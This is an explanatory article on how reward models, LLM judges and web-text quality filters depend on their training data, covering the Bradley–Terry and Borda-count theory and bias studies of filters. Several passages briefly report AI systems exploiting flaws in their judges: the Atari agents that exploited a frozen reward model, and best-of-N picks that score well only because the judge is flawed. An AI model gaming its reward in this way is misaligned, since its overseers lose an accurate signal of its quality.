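# Whether a trained model's judgement of output quality depends on its training distribution

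## How a model learns to judge output

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares outputs by quality. The outputs are usually texts, now mostly written by language models. Developers use learned judges because human readers are slow and cost money, and a model in training produces far more answers than people could read.

Models that judge text quality are called reward models in chatbot training, metrics in translation and summarisation, and quality filters in web-text cleaning. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and metrics do the same job, since both take in generated content and score its quality. He found that citations between the research fields made up less than 10% of the total, and he complains that the fields repeat each other's mistakes.

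All these systems learn to judge quality from examples that someone selected and that a person or another model labelled. This raises the questions of how far their judgements depend on the choice of examples and labels, and whether a standard of good output exists apart from those choices.

### Training a reward model

A reward model is a model trained to give a response to a prompt a single score for quality. Developers start from an existing language model (the base model), which has already been trained on a very large body of text (the pretraining text). They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a new one. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's LLaMA 7B), and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of that list.

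The next step uses preference pairs, each of which is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The label marks GPT-4's answer as the preferred one.

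To learn from that label, the reward model needs a rule connecting scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses, and r is the score. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability, with equal scores giving 50%.

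Training then minimises the log loss, which for one pair is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). The loss is small when the model gives the labelled winner a high probability and large when it does not. In the South African pair, using invented scores, the model might start by giving the Zuma answer 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer, the labelled winner, 0.1. The difference is −0.3, so the winner gets a probability of about 43%, and the loss is 0.85. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the Ramaphosa score relative to the other. If the scores later reach 1.5 for Ramaphosa and −0.5 for Zuma, the difference is 2, the probability is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. The pair then has less effect on further changes to the scores, because that effect is proportional to one minus the winner's probability, which has fallen from 0.57 to 0.12. The algorithm does this for all the pairs together,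 and the final weights are a compromise among them.

In this procedure, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves it at 88%, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues express this in statistical terms, saying that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

The label also comes without a reason. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer, more polite and more hedged. A model that had learned to prefer longer answers would fit this pair as well as one that had learned to prefer correct answers. Only pairs in which the correct answer is shorter can separate the two rules, and there are few such pairs if the longer answer is nearly always the correct one in the data. The training distribution, meaning the kinds of prompts, responses and labels a judge was trained on and how often each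 occurred, therefore affects which rule the judge learns.

Researchers usually test a trained judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the labelled winner the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind. In many of its pairs, one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other answer's code.

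### Judges that write out a verdict

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the same material and states its verdict in words, often with reasons. Anyone can make one by writing instructions for an ordinary chatbot. Developers can also fine-tune a model for the job by training it further on examples of judging, as with JudgeLM and Prometheus. If they need a numerical score, they can calculate it from the model's probabilities. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a method in which the model is prompted for a final verdict of "A" or "B". The score for A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token "A" (a token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step).

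A reward model's new layer is useless until it has been trained on preference pairs, whereas a prompted LLM judge needs no pairs of its own. The judge's standard comes from its pretraining text, the preference data its makers used to turn it into an assistant, and the instructions in the prompt. Outsiders can rarely inspect the first two, so it is much harder to find out what the judge was trained on than it is for a small reward model with a public dataset.

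A judge's written reasons are a limited guide to what its verdict depends on. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that lists criteria, compares two responses on each criterion, and then names a winner. When they rewarded it only for naming the right winner, its accuracy on winners rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on the criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%, measured against reference evaluations that another language model had written from human comments. A judge can therefore become more accurate at picking winners even as its stated reasons become less accurate. To find out what the verdict depends on, a reader has to vary the inputs and see how the verdict changes.

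### What people use them for in 2026

Models that judge output were first used to provide a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes responses, and a reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

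Labs have since changed how they score outputs. For mathematics and code, they can often check the answer automatically. For everything else, many now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an LLM judge scores one at a time before a program combines the results. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The network that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek still collects human annotations, but needs only a small, varied set. Rubrics still require a judge, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the training signal comes to depend strongly on the quality of the model that does the checking.

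A judge can also choose among finished samples. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the top score. This needs no further training, but a larger N raises the chance that some response scores well because of a flaw in the judge.

The most visible use of LLM judges is probably evaluating the output of companies' products, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments. The same study compared the judges and found that a model's rank could change by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so the best judge on one benchmark may not be the best on another.

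A judge can also filter the data that another model will train on. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes this procedure for ELMOD, a small German-first language model for phones. An LLM judge, Mistral-Small-24B, rated the educational quality of a sample of the corpus from 0 to 5. A simple regression model, trained to predict those ratings, then scored the entire corpus and put 53% of the text in the lowest band, as non-educational. Filtering of this kind can pass one judge's standard on to later judges, because the text that survives becomes the pretraining text of a new model, and somebody may later build a judge on that model.

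### Two questions that people run together

Researchers saw early on that a reward model would have to work outside its training data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wrote that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. But a reward model must also be accurate "off-policy", meaning in situations that the system in training has never visited, because its scores are supposed to steer that system towards untried good behaviour and away from untried bad behaviour. The general term for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a judge trained on and the data it has to judge.

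RLHF produces such a shift by design. Training changes the policy, the policy starts to write things that were rare or absent in the preference data, and, as Liu and colleagues stress, good accuracy on the old responses guarantees nothing about the new ones. (In Atari games, agents learned to exploit a reward model that researchers had frozen.)

All of this concerns whether a judge becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data when a right answer exists. Leike and colleagues assume that there is a right answer. They write that with unlimited data "from the right distribution" and a large enough model, one could learn the correct reward function. They expressly leave out the question of whose preferences should count.

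The other question is whether different training data would have taught the judge a different ranking. For example, two publishers could each train a reward model on the same thousand short stories, labelled by their own editors. If one publisher's editors prefer spare prose and the other's prefer ornate prose, the two models will rank the stories differently, even if each predicts its own editors' labels almost perfectly, including on new stories.

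A judge's pairwise accuracy can drop because it generalises poorly to new material or because the test labels reflect a different standard, so the two causes are easy to confuse. For example, a judge trained on one publisher's labels scores lower on a second publisher's labels because it still applies the first publisher's standard. High accuracy on new material, meanwhile, shows little about whether the judge's standard depends on who labelled its training data if the same editors, or people with the same taste, also labelled the test.

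*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built mostly from human prompts that no earlier test had used. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of that drop. But the judge must also pick one right answer out of four, which cuts the chance score from 50% to 25%, and the new test was meant to be harder, so the drop is not a measurement of distribution shift.

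### Where the dependence comes in

The pretraining text comes first and shapes the features that the base model extracts, which a reward model uses to compute its scores. To isolate the text's effect, a researcher would keep the preference pairs the same and change the base model. Malik and colleagues found that different starting models gave reward models different strengths, even within one model family. But those starting models had already been through post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, so the differences may not come from the pretraining text alone.

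What a judge learns also depends on which prompts and responses people compared. If the score is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to a logistic regression on the *differences* between the features of two responses, so the data can't determine a weight for a feature that never differs within a pair. For example, if both answers in every training pair were formal, the judge has learned nothing from those pairs about whether formality is good, and any preference it shows about formality must come from somewhere else. How often each comparison appears can also matter, and there is a proof of this for some reward models.

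The labellers affect the model's judgement separately from the choice of pairs, since a different group could label the same pairs. The basic Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as having the same preferences. A common extension gives each annotator a reliability number β and multiplies the score difference by it. With a difference of 2, an annotator with β = 1 picks the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. As long as β is positive, both annotators still have the same ranking and one is just noisier, so this extension cannot represent a difference in preferences like the one between the two publishing houses. Representing that difference requires scores that vary by person or group, which some of the newer methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues have.

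Pretraining text, comparisons and annotators all help shape the judge. Its judgement also depends, in a different way, on how much the outputs it later evaluates differ from its training data. This difference can arise after training, without any change to the judge, when newer models write in a new style or a policy learns which outputs score well.

### What a fixed standard could mean

A fixed standard is a ranking of outputs by quality that does not depend on the judge's training data. People who assert or deny that one exists can mean quite different things.

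Output quality may mean correctness that can be checked. For example, tests can check code, and a text search can check whether a response to "Answer without the letter u" contains a u. This standard doesn't depend on any judge's training, but it can't rank all responses. Malik and colleagues included questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The answer key ranks all seven above every wrong answer but doesn't rank them against each other. On most prompts, many acceptable responses differ only in ways that no answer key covers.

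Output quality may mean a stable human verdict, one that a new group of careful readers would reach again. This stability can partly be measured, and it looks weak in the older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on them tops out between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. The definition also depends on whether the verdict is an average over everyone, a particular group's, or the individual user's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns that a judge's stable scores do not by themselves establish agreement with people.

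Or they may mean a ranking that well-trained judges converge on, even when different teams trained them on different data. This version needs no answer key or panel of readers, so it is the only one of the three that could cover everything a judge scores. But the ranking can differ from human verdicts. Gehrmann asked several LLM judges whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters on that dataset had agreed 73% of the time. Yet an older model trained on human labels for this one task matched the human verdicts better than either. Gehrmann thinks the two judges rely on similar features in the text, which could be marks of a good summary or just habits that the two models share.

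## Why a reward score depends on which answers were compared

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons between responses. A win over a weak response should count for less than a win over a strong one, and the Bradley–Terry model corrects for this much as chess ratings do. The correction is exact if people's preferences have the form the model assumes. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved that when preferences don't have this form, the scores depend on which responses were compared and how often, even with unlimited data.

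### What the best-fitting scores get right

The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. For any two responses y and z, P(y ≻ z) is the fixed probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. The sampling distribution π, which gives each response's share of the training data, can change. Each training pair consists of two independent draws from π, and a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score, so neither noise nor a small network can explain the result.

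A response's average win rate against the sampled responses is then

W(y) = Σ_z π(z) P(y ≻ z)

where a response that meets a copy of itself wins 50% of the time. Proposition 2 in the paper says that the best-fitting scores r reproduce this average for every response in the sample:

Σ_z π(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z π(z) P(y ≻ z)

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and the right side is the real one.

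To see why, consider how the log loss pulls on a single score. Suppose that people prefer y to z with probability p, while the current scores give y a probability of q. The loss pulls r(y) up with a strength of 1 − q whenever y wins, and down with a strength of q whenever y loses. On average the pull is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. Adding up all of y's opponents gives

pull on r(y) = π(y) Σ_z π(z) [P(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))]

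At the best fit, every pull is zero. Since y appears in the data, π(y) is not zero, so the sum must be zero, as the proposition states.

So the fit can be wrong about every individual pair even though it gets every average right. An overestimate of y's chances against one opponent can cancel an underestimate against another, and the sampling distribution determines how large one error must be to offset the other.

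### An example in which first place changes hands

Suppose A is a joke reply that 60% of people like better than any plain reply and 40% can't stand, B is a good plain reply, and C is a sloppy plain reply. People then prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. Suppose they also prefer B to C 90% of the time.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce these numbers. In that model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so A should beat C at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time, but the real figure is 60%.

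If the three responses appear equally often, A's average win rate is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567 and B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.600, so B ranks first, but A ranks first if A and B each make up 45% of the data and C only 10%. The table also gives the best-fitting scores, with C's score set to zero because only differences between scores matter.

| Shares of A, B, C | | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
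| Equal | Average win rate | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| | Fitted score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | Average win rate | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.275 |
| | Fitted score | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0 |

B leads because it easily beats C, and it gets fewer of those wins when C is rare. If A and B split the rest of the data evenly, A overtakes B once C's share drops below 25%, even though preferences within each pair haven't changed. A developer could cause this switch just by retiring the weak model that wrote answers like C.

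The scores must rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. For a response with score s, the fitted model predicts an average win rate of Σ_z π(z) σ(s − r(z)). This formula is the same for every response and increases with s, so a response with a higher predicted average has a higher score. By Proposition 2, the predicted averages equal the actual ones.

### The general proof

According to Theorem 2 in the same paper, the scores must depend somewhat on sampling whenever the model does not fit. If the best scores under π give the wrong probability for even one pair, some other sampling distribution over the same responses leads to different scores.

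The proof constructs that distribution. Suppose that the fit is wrong about y against z. Halve every response's share, and give the freed half of the data to z. Under this new distribution, y's average win rate becomes

W′(y) = ½ W(y) + ½ P(y ≻ z)

The same equation holds for the averages that the old scores predict, with the fitted probability in place of P(y ≻ z). By Proposition 2, the old scores gave the correct W(y), but they gave the wrong P(y ≻ z), so they now predict the wrong average for y. Proposition 2 also applies to the new distribution, so the best fit there must predict the correct average. The old scores are therefore no longer the best fit.

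In the example with equal shares, the fitted scores predict that A beats C 74% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%. Raising C's share to two-thirds, following the method in the proof, makes A's actual average win rate 58%, while the old scores predict 65%.

As printed, the theorem claims slightly more, namely that the score difference between y and z itself changes. The argument above shows only that some difference involving y does. A proof in a later paper closes the gap. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, put nearly all of the sampling on y and z. Other opponents then contribute almost nothing to y's average, so the fit has to get that one pair almost exactly right, and the old, wrong value cannot survive. They conclude that the fit is the same under every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry. (Their result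 is about direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model but uses the same log loss.)

These theorems show that scores move, but not how far, or whether any two responses swap places. For any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a clear best response and show that the choice of sampling can rank it anywhere except last. They also prove that the order can never change if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that people prefer the best of three responses to the worst at least as strongly as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. Under that condition, a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so it has the higher average win rate however the opponents are weighted. The joke reply example violates the condition,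 because A beats B head to head but B does much better than A against C. These ranking results are for a different training method, identity preference optimisation, but they carry over to reward models because that method's solution ranks responses by the same average win rates (before any adjustment for the starting model).

Developers rarely draw both responses in a real dataset's pairs independently. They may, for instance, always pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe how training under any such scheme finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, weighting the error on each pair by how often it appears. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The model therefore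 fits frequent pairs well at the expense of rare ones. Its scores may also rank responses differently from their raw win rates, because each response can face a different mix of opponents.

They checked this on synthetic data with two sets of preferences. One set fit the Bradley–Terry model, and they altered the other so that it did not fit but had the same closest Bradley–Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fit and 6.6 points for those that did not. More data reduced both errors, but no amount would bring the second to zero.

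### Borda count and hidden differences between labellers

The rule that reward models follow here is the Borda count, long known in voting theory. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. This is equivalent to scoring candidates by their average share of head-to-head wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses exactly by Borda count. If some pairs are compared more often than others, Proposition 2 gives a weighted version of the same rule. A well-known weakness of Borda elections is that a candidate who cannot win can still determine who does, as C does in the example.

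Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not available to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American high-school students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention them. Including the information would still benefit customers more on average, because it is a small nuisance to the majority but very valuable to the minority.

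The discrepancy arises because a comparison records which response somebody prefers, but not by how much. Borda count in effect averages labellers' percentile rankings of each response, so one person's strong preference counts no more than another's mild one. The paper proves that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, the learned order does match the order of average benefit if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response, independently.

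In a small simulation, each option was worth its nominal value, between 0 and 1, except that options above 0.8 were worth either twice that value or nothing, with equal probability. These risky options had the highest average value, but Borda count ranked them near the middle because they lost nearly all their comparisons half of the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

They also ran an experiment on real preference data from Anthropic. For half of the pairs, labellers had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model did so for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness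 model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness pairs, their accuracies were 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2%, respectively. The verdicts clearly depended on the training data, but the two halves differed in their conversations as well as their labelling instructions.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range signals that the labels conflict for some unseen reason. When they ranked responses by the bottom of the range (the first percentile), one version's jailbreak rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way makes the model cautious where labellers disagree, but it doesn't establish which group is right.

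Hidden differences between users can also cause the misfit that Theorem 2 requires, even if each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that half of all users give A, B and C scores of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half choose at random. Together they prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two comparisons would predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. The actual figure is 75%, because the first half almost always choose A and the other half choose it 50% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the single reward model fitted to such a mixture as the utility of a "mythical" user, who may not resemble anyone in the population.

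Gölz and colleagues then asked how badly real users can fare on average when a policy serves this mythical user. They measured this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. For RLHF, distortion grows at least in proportion to β, which measures how reliable users' choices are. If training must also keep the policy close to its starting point, distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can be arbitrarily large at any given β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. The researchers do not estimate how close ordinary training comes to these worst cases.

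They point out that the same reasoning applies to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. Its ranking can therefore depend on which chatbots the site pits against each other, and how often.

### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

A group's preferences can even go round in a circle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom privately scores three responses:

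| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person ranks the responses consistently. But persons 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, persons 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. So a randomly chosen person has a two-thirds chance of preferring response 1 to response 2, and the same chance of preferring 2 to 3, or 3 to 1.

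A reward model cannot represent a circular preference, because three scores cannot each be higher than the next all the way round. For these three people, which response scores highest therefore depends only on how often each one appears in the data. With equal sampling, every response has an average win rate of 50%, so all three get the same score. If response 2 makes up half of the data and the others a quarter each, response 1 comes first with 54%, because it beats the most common opponent. By the same arithmetic, response 2 comes first if response 3 is the most common, and response 3 comes first if response 1 is.

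This can become a practical problem when developers train in rounds, with each new policy writing the next round's responses. Chen and colleagues proved that with cyclic preferences, such a policy can keep shifting towards whichever response beats the one it currently favours, and never settle. It is less clear how often real preferences are cyclic. Their experiments used human ratings of several qualities of each response, but they created the cycles themselves by picking a quality at random for each comparison. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, in which the choice of comparisons does not change the ranking. Those counts partly reflect how they built the preferences, so they don't show how common cycles are among people.

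### Comparing two responses directly

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best output for each pair is the share of people who prefer the first response. Changing how often a pair appears does not change this share, and fitting one pair better no longer makes the model less accurate on another. Sampling still determines which pairs the model is trained on.

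An LLM judge that compares two answers is also a pairwise model, so Theorem 2 does not apply to its individual verdicts. But if someone combines those verdicts into one Bradley–Terry score per response or per chatbot, the scores again depend on which answers were compared.

The paper avoids the need for a single score by using a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. In the A, B, C example, that policy always gives answer A, whatever the shares in the training data, because A wins 60% of its comparisons with either alternative. In the three-person circle, it picks each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues found that when each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a lower worst-case distortion than this one, which guarantees about half of β. They also found that this guarantee holds however the pairs are sampled.

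A pairwise model is fully independent of which answers were compared only in the ideal limit. Munos and colleagues concede that with finite data or an imperfect network, it may still depend on the choice of comparisons, because it will be more accurate where it has seen more of them. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than a reward model's, but they did not measure it. Their text summarisation experiments compared whole training methods, and they say the results did not establish which approach is better.

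A judge that reads both responses still depends on who labelled its training data, so the two publishers with different tastes would get different judges.

### When a single fixed score exists

If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, only one set of scores is correct, up to an added constant. Those scores make every term in the pull formula zero, so reweighting the terms does not change them. Uneven sampling then only affects how much data a developer needs to estimate each score well.

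Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one source and the losing response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. A developer might meet this condition by always labelling a strong model's answers as winners over a weak model's. But the score would then measure how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, and replacing either model would change it. So a score can be unaffected by reweighting and still depend on how the developer built the dataset. The guarantee may fail if the developer makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then not independent.

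Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a statistical test of whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. The test needs only a few comparisons per pair when there are many items. They also found that a small departure from the model can make a Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking, and that the departure needed shrinks as the number of items grows. This need not conflict with the Borda theorem, because the theorem covers scores fitted with the log loss, while Makur and Singh work largely with spectral methods, which estimate the scores differently.

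Such a test is hard to apply to ordinary preference data. If each prompt has only two responses, Bradley–Terry fits any split of votes between them perfectly, since a single score difference can produce any probability. A misfit can show up only if people have compared at least three responses to the same prompt.

### Responses that nobody compared

The theorem also doesn't cover responses outside the training data. Such a response has π(y) = 0, so the pull on its score is always zero and the loss doesn't determine the score. In an actual reward model, the network determines it. The network computes all scores from shared weights, so a comparison on one prompt changes the scores of responses to other prompts. The proofs leave this out by treating each response's score as a free parameter, and Gölz and colleagues explicitly set aside generalisation between prompts.

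Sharing weights makes the scores more likely to depend on which pairs were sampled. Even if human preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the network may be unable to represent the correct scores, perhaps because they depend on a feature that its base model does not extract. Training then finds the closest scores that the network can represent, and which scores are closest depends on how often each pair appears in the training data.

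Pukdee and colleagues measured how much a reward model's accuracy changes when its whole training dataset is replaced. They built four reward models on the same base model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained only a scoring layer for each. Each model learned from 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, after another reward model had relabelled them. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4%, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, which both emphasise safety, reached 74.8% and 74.0%. The researchers attribute much of the gap to coverage, because safety comparisons provide little information about the differences that matter among general-purpose answers. But the four datasets also had different labellers and labelling rules, so the experiment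 cannot show how much of the gap came from unfamiliar material and how much from different labelling standards.

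## Text-quality filters and their reference texts

Text-quality filters are small classifiers used to select web pages that are good enough to train a language model on. Researchers can retrain them with little compute while changing only one thing, which isolates the effect of that change better than swapping whole preference datasets.

Web crawls contain far more text than developers want. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of Common Crawl, the usual source, at around 250 billion pages. Much of the web is repeated boilerplate such as privacy policies.

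### How a filter scores a page

To build a filter, a developer chooses reference texts that seem good, such as Wikipedia articles, and takes a random sample of web pages. The developer then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Each page's quality score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page belongs to the reference group, and the developer keeps the pages that score highest.

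In this procedure, each text's label records only where the text came from. Nobody rates the pages for quality, so an excellent blog post in the random sample counts as a negative example.

An ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of each group would give page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of drawing such a page from the reference texts and from the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose that recipes make up 10% of both the reference texts and the web, while mathematical proofs make up 2% of the reference texts and 0.5% of the web. A recipe then scores 0.5 and a proof 0.8, even though the reference texts contain five times as many recipes.

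### The GPT-3 filter and school newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for its language model GPT-3. For positive examples, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a large collection of books) and OpenWebText (pages linked from popular Reddit posts). The negative examples were 240 million words from a September 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl.

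The classifier, a logistic regression on short sequences of words, reached an F1 score of 90.4% on new text from the same sources. F1 combines the share of accepted texts that were reference texts with the share of reference texts that the classifier accepted. The classifier was therefore good at recognising text from its sources, but this score doesn't measure how well it recognised quality.

They then scored 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. In a regression on 968 of the schools, each of the following was associated with an average score about one percentage point higher: a doubling of local home values, a quadrupling of school size, a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, and a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. Public schools scored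 1.5 points higher than private ones, other things being equal.

These effects are small, and together the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The regression also does not show why the scores differ. Newspapers at richer schools may be better edited, or may cover different subjects. Subject had a much larger effect in a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces. Compared with articles about food, articles about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points.

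The score mostly did not agree with other standards of quality, as it should if it measured quality in general. Articles from reliable news outlets scored no higher than articles from outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy. Among 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the correlation between score and grade was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, with essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scoring 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and even scored lower than fan fiction. Yet some of the prizewinners came from Books3, one of the filter's reference sources.

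Gururangan and colleagues conclude that there is no simple, universal standard for high-quality text, and they note that fact-checkers, examiners and prize juries have their own biases. One filter's failure cannot show that no universal standard exists, so their results support a narrower claim, that this filter's score is a poor guide to accuracy, exam grades or literary merit.

### Changing only the reference texts

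The school study used one set of reference texts, so it could not show what a different set would have done. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested this by training the same kind of classifier, with the same negative examples, on each of four sets of reference texts from earlier work on language models. They then scored pages from 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, and used the "about" pages to identify each site's main topic and, for individuals' sites, the owner's occupation.

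Each filter kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and the table shows some of the groups kept at the highest rates. A filter that ignored topic and occupation would keep about 10% of every group.

| Reference texts | Topics kept most often | Occupations and roles kept most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3 | News and media (27%), film (24%) | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) |
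| OpenWebText | News and media (32%), writing and books (20%) | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%), clubs (23%) | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%), film (25%) | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) |

Only the reference texts changed, so they must have caused these differences. Lucy and colleagues suggest that the filters may be selecting pages whose subjects fit the reference texts. But the reference sets differ in both subject and style, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

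The filters overlapped more in what they rejected. Home inspectors were among the five most affected occupations under all four filters, with 20% to 33% of their pages in the lowest-scoring tenth.

The scores don't depend only on the reference texts. The researchers also built a filter that scores pages by their perplexity (how surprising they are) to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Its average scores for the 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier. One reason may be that a perplexity filter has no negative examples, so its scores depend on how closely a page resembles Wikipedia and not on how rare such pages are elsewhere.

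### Filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how filters treat African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. They used a dialect classifier to pick equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and often found on Wikipedia. They then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on both sets of pages.

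Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, even though one might expect filters trained on Wikipedia to remove these pages most often. The dialect of a filter's reference texts is therefore not enough to predict how the filter will handle a given dialect.

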